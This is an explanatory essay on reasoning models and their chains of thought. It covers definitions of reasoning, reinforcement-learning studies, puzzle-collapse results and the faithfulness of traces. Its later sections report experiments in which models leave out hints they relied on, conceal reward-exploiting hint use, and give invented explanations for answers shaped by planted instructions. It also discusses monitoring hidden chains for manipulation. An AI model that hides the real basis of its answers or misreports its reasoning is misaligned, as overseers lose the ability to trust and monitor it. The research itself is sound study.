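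Such phrases became more common with training, but they are not all equally good signs of a correct answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in 15,282 responses from open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the test, self-correction appeared in 3–15% of the ordinary models' responses and 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses. Expressions of doubt rose from 4–28% to 25–85%, but in text-only models, responses that contained them were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than responses that did not.

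Hard questions probably explain part of that, since they produce both doubt and mistakes. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared one reasoning model's repeated attempts at the same questions. Doubt then made almost no difference to accuracy, while attempts with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was one of the strongest signs of a correct answer, but training had hardly made it more common. That result is less certain because the model that labelled the responses could see the correct answers, which may have influenced how it judged confidence.

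### "Thinking" as a product

The companies described this work in the language of human thought. OpenAI compared o1 to a person who thinks for a long time before answering a difficult question, and used "time spent thinking" as another name for test-time compute. Wei put "think" in quotation marks in his slides, but also used the psychological terms that Kojima and colleagues had borrowed, assigning next-word prediction to "system 1" and chain of thought to "system 2". Google had a "thinking mode" for Gemini 2.0 by December 2024. DeepSeek's training prompt described an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind", so the output could be expected to sound like someone thinking.

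OpenAI hid o1's raw chains and showed users a summary written by the model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. "Assuming it is faithful and legible", OpenAI wrote, the hidden chain makes it possible to "read the mind" of the model, for example to look for signs that it is manipulating the user. This claim depends on that assumption, which training may not satisfy. As *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't require the chain to be what produced it.

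OpenAI did see a danger in training the chain to comply with its policies or please users. It said it could not do this because the model must be free "to express its thoughts in unaltered form". But the same post describes teaching o1 the company's safety rules and how to reason about them. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the pressure to follow the rules was applied to something other than the text of the chain, and OpenAI did not explain how it kept that pressure off the chain. By contrast, when DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless, it judged the whole response, including the reasoning.

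### From a logical process to intermediate tokens

Huang and Chang's *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (December 2022) defined reasoning as "thinking about something in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience to reach a conclusion. They acknowledged that research on language models had no clear definition of its own, and said in a footnote that their use of the word did not imply that the models truly reason.

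In an April 2025 lecture, Zhou defined reasoning much more loosely, as any intermediate tokens between the input and the output. By this definition, a model asked to join the last letters of "artificial intelligence" has reasoned if it first writes that the letters are "l" and "e", but not if it immediately replies "le". The intermediate tokens don't have to be logical or true, so a chain full of mistakes also counts.

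Zhou's own main example shows the gap between the two definitions. The task is to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once, with only addition and multiplication. In its trace, Gemini 2.0 factors 2025 as 45 × 45 and then looks for two groups that each make 45, as a good human solver might. Its answer, (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1), does equal 2025, but it leaves out the 6, even though the output states that every number is used exactly once. (A correct second group would be 3 × 6 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1.) The slide presents the example as evidence of a "human-like reasoning process", which returns to the everyday meaning of "reasoning", although Zhou also reminded students that language models "are not humans".

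Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objected that reasoning had become "a function of the format of the model output" when it should refer to a logical process. Like Shanahan, Højer argued from next-token prediction, which doesn't guarantee the same answer to two logically equivalent questions. Højer proposed the word "inference" instead, and suggested measuring how much a model's predictions change when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic.

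The proposed measurement is useful whatever one calls the process. The argument from next-token probabilities is weaker. Any computer with finite memory, including one running a proof checker, moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, so describing a system this way cannot show that it lacks logic. The word "inference" is also ambiguous, since engineers use it for running any trained model and logicians use it for drawing a conclusion.

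An operational definition like Zhou's is useful because researchers can apply it without first agreeing on what thinking is. They can count intermediate tokens, remove them and measure the effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues' theorem about written steps needs only this kind of definition. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also asks what reasoning means "operationally", and attributes the rise of reasoning models to the fact that programs can check the results of many reasoning tasks. The definition works well as long as "reasoning" keeps this narrow meaning, but it causes confusion when people take "reasoning model" to mean that the steps are valid or that they show how the model reached its answer.

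### New ability, or old ability brought out?

A second dispute was whether training had taught models anything new. There was already evidence that models could produce chains of thought without special training or a special prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models a bare question and looked at the continuations from the ten most probable first tokens instead of just the top one. One question said that I have 3 apples and my dad has 2 more than I do, and asked how many we have in total. The most probable continuation was "5 apples", but one that began with a different token gave the dad's 5 apples first and then the correct total of 8.

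Continuations that contained a chain of thought usually ended in a more confident answer, as measured by the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. Wang and Zhou selected for this confidence and raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version trained to follow instructions. The method found fewer chains on complex artificial tasks. They thought worked examples in a prompt actually taught the model how to proceed on those tasks.

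In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem.

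An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

A base model given enough attempts will get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the chains by hand for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same trend in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the chain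 and the answer were correct, and reported that a trained 32-billion-parameter model then beat its base at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Lucky answers therefore seem to matter more on some tests than on the problems Yue and colleagues checked.

Research on models' internals suggests that reasoning training makes new use of representations the base model already has. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a similar pattern of activity linked to backtracking in a base model and a reasoning model, but strengthening it made only the reasoning model backtrack. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes a related view, that base models already know how to reason and thinking models learn when to do it.

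Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the change from training comes from a few token choices. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Method | AIME 2022–2025, one attempt |
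|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

One opening word thus recovered about a third of the gain, which recalls Kojima and colleagues' experiments with opening phrases. The substitutions recovered 90.5%. Training added more than the 4% figure suggests. Most of the words in a response are routine, as they are in a human proof, but 4% of an average 6,217-token response is about 250 choices. The trained model had to supply them, and each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

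Training can also extend what a model is able to solve, at least with help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They trained it on a few solutions from a teacher, then applied reinforcement learning, repeating this cycle three times. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found, so this fits Yue and colleagues' observation that a model can acquire new patterns from a stronger model's traces. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have discovered them.

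For small and medium-sized models, ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make reliable what the base model could already do occasionally. This reliability matters because a correct solution that appears once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. R1's base model may have picked up some of its reasoning habits from other AI systems, since DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's training data included some web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The experiments with repeated attempts also used much smaller models than R1's base, with at most 32 billion parameters compared with 671 billion. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually give a model abilities that its base lacks.

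## Which doubts survived the arrival of reasoning models?

Reasoning models solved many problems that prompted models could not, but critics still doubted how far the ability extended. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that these models failed completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles were long enough. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules.

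### The collapse on long puzzles

The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other three puzzles involve rearranging blocks, swapping two sets of checkers, and ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with their non-reasoning counterparts. They ran each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and used a simulator to check every move.

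On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on larger ones, but as the puzzles kept growing, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the failures began at around 8 disks. As the reasoning models neared the size at which they failed completely, they wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help, even though the model then only had to carry it out.

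Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, while acknowledging that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. Solution length alone did not explain the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suspected that the model had seen few such crossings in training.

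Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It correctly pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three people, yet Apple had marked models down for failing to solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the same limit. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed on a solvable version with three pairs and a boat for two.

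Lawsen's other objection was that models run out of room to write the moves. After commenters corrected an assumption behind the original calculation, it left room for 12 disks at ten tokens per move, but the models had failed well before that. Lawsen then argued that they choose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of moves, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials. This shows that they could give the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could work it out, since many programming textbooks contain the program.

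*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a more convincing explanation of the falling accuracy. The task was to give the first part of a 10-disk solution, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised answer would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the required number of moves grew, following the curve that small random errors would produce as they accumulated. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the 5-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the 7-disk puzzle in 28% and the 9-disk puzzle in 0.6%. Plotted against the number of disks, accuracy appears to drop suddenly, even though the error rate per move is constant. The explanation does not account for the shorter traces, however.

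The evidence on newer models is less clear. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still argues for a limit of this kind. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" in an interview for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, John Pavlus's July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He gave no scores, so his remark doesn't show whether these models avoid the collapse or only reach it on harder puzzles.

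### What a checked proof settles

In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a whole class of notoriously difficult problems. Scott Aaronson described the proof in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). It comes with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

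The claim that reasoning models can't solve hard problems is no longer plausible after results like these. But the results don't contradict Apple's measurements, because the tests have different standards for success. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard any number of failed attempts, while Apple's puzzles counted every attempt, and one wrong move among hundreds of routine ones made an attempt fail.

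A proof checked in Lean shows that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof, because Lean would accept the same file from a person or from a program that had tried steps at random. Lean never examines the trace that the model wrote beforehand, so a valid proof can follow a trace full of errors.

Outsiders could not examine the trace for the unit distance problem either. OpenAI released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Bubeck, however, told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

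### Correct answers, invalid traces

Even a complete trace is hard to check step by step when it runs to pages of loose English. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training small models on traces that a program could check. The models, with about 380 million parameters, were taught to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Their training traces recorded the work of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest total of steps so far and estimated steps remaining. A program can replay such a trace and detect mistakes, such as exploring a wall.

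The researchers then shuffled the search traces between mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but had a different maze's trace.

| Training data | New mazes of the same type | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves | Valid traces among correct answers, same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | |
| Paths with correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Paths with swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0% |

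Writing a trace made the models much more accurate, but whether the trace was related to the maze made little difference. Reinforcement learning widened the gap on mazes of the same type, raising accuracy to 89.6% for the model with correct traces and 99.5% for the one with swapped traces. In a model trained on another kind of maze, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

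Accuracy dropped when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, then recovered as they swapped nearly all of them. They concluded that consistency matters more than meaning. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on swapped traces learns to ignore their content and uses the extra tokens for hidden computation, as Pfau and colleagues' models did with dots. A model trained on a mixture would be unable to distinguish useful traces from swapped ones.

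The result did not carry over to arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained even smaller models on artificial grade-school word problems with up to 15 operations. On 15-operation problems, the model trained on correct traces scored 98.8%, compared with 19.9% for the one trained on swapped traces and 24.7% for the one trained without traces. The content of the traces mattered here, but it didn't have to be intact. When the researchers scrambled the words in roughly the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace, the model still scored 98.5%, although none of the traces it wrote were valid.

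Even the model trained only on correct traces often wrote invalid ones when problems were harder than those in its training. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. In one problem, for example, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. A step that needs the number of glands per manatee but uses the number of manatees still gets the right result, but the checking program rejects it.

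About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so a reader could spot the error only by comparing them with the problem. These traces accounted for roughly 16% of the correct answers. Most of the other invalid traces contained text that the program could not parse. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since always answering zero would score about 15%.

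### The case against "thinking"

Drawing on this research, the Arizona State group argues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) that calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" encourages people to read them as a record of thought. Rewarding correct answers doesn't keep the traces valid, and models that learn from human writing will sound human whatever purpose the tokens serve. In a separate experiment, members of the group found that people shown a trace trusted the answer more, whether or not the answer was correct. The group recommends checking the solution rather than relying on the trace.

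They also dismiss R1-Zero's "aha moment". They argue that a person who says "aha" may have had a sudden change of mind, but the only difference for the model is one more token in its text. This argument proves less than it seems to, because a few tokens can change everything that follows, as Zhang and colleagues' substitutions showed. The word "wait" may do so even if nothing like surprise came before it.

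A larger limitation, which Kambhampati and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that their most rigorous results come from small models trained on one formal task, because the long traces of models like R1 are nearly impossible to check. A model trained from scratch on mazes has no exposure to English and produces traces only for mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they retrained a general model with 8 billion parameters, but Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from their own small models to the most advanced ones.

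An experiment on much larger models shows that the content of a trace can strongly affect the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. DeepSeek-R1 almost always included the item they expected, in this case Einstein. When they inserted a line in the trace telling the model to leave that item out because it hated humans, R1 included it only 26.4% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that every ordinary step affects the answer, because an order to avoid Einstein is much blunter than a step in a calculation.

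The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. R1 gave the real cause, the reason inserted into its trace, in only 5.1% of cases. Otherwise it offered respectable explanations, such as wanting a variety of fields.

### Do traces leave out what mattered?

A trace can also omit the cause of the model's answer. In April 2025, Anthropic published a version of Turpin and colleagues' experiment that gave reasoning models hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. The table shows how often the trace mentioned a hint that the model had used.

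| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Hints of the kind that involved unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude on harder mathematics and programming problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rates levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned using the hint in less than 2% of cases. Anthropic cautioned that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. On harder problems, a model might have to write down what it relied on.

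In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) objected to calling every such omission unfaithful. They argued that a short text can't report everything that happens in a large network, so a chain can be incomplete without being false. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, then sampled many chains per question. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares were still mentioned almost as rarely as before.

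The distinction between incomplete and false is useful, but the 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but someone who read a single chain would usually see no mention. Zaman and Srivastava's stronger evidence is that a hint can influence the answer partly through the chain, even when the chain doesn't mention it. The written argument then helps produce the answer, but the reader doesn't learn why the model favoured that argument.

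Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, this time on the grounds that the comparison makes little sense between continents.

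A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one of them and its mistakes matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. A model can pass this test and still leave an influence out of its stated reasoning, as long as the influence doesn't make it contradict itself. So Claude could score 0.04% here and still leave out three-quarters of the hints it used in Anthropic's test.

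A model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this in nine open models by converting internal activations into probabilities for words. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and checked at each step whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Internal commitment and the written trace agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model wrote the step while its internal answer hardly changed. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

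The threshold is low for yes-or-no questions, because an undecided model might give each answer a probability of about 0.5, but the overall result changed little at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The experiment undermines the assumption that a model reaches its answer at the point where the answer appears in the trace. However, the text a model writes after reaching an answer is not necessarily a pretence.

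### After the mathematical successes

Pavlus, who had covered AI for about ten years, wrote in Quanta Magazine about no longer being able to reconcile the headlines. One month researchers reported that reasoning models collapsed on puzzles, and the next month the models were winning gold medals in mathematics. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose work had found models using superficial shortcuts on reasoning tests, told Pavlus that chain of thought works, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful and much of it can be removed.

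Critics conceded more after the models' mathematical successes, but they did not change how they interpreted the traces. Kambhampati called these "wondrous times" and accepted that the models can solve such problems, but hypothesized that they do so by "approximate retrieval", which falls somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, writing a trace is like muttering to jog one's memory, where the exact words matter little as long as they bring back something useful.

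New mathematics makes this hypothesis harder to defend. According to Aaronson's post, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. If retrieval includes combining remembered pieces into something nobody had written before, it is hard to say what evidence would distinguish it from reasoning.

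Bubeck, on the other side of the debate, was equally unmoved and thought it more productive to discuss what the models can do. But some doubts about traces come from inside the AI industry. Pavel Izmailov of New York University, who also works for Anthropic and belonged to its original reasoning-model team, told Pavlus that reinforcement learning probably does not encourage faithful chains. Pavlus, who had been putting "reasoning" in quotation marks, expected to need them less often. He compared the term to "horsepower", which people use for engines without believing there are horses inside.
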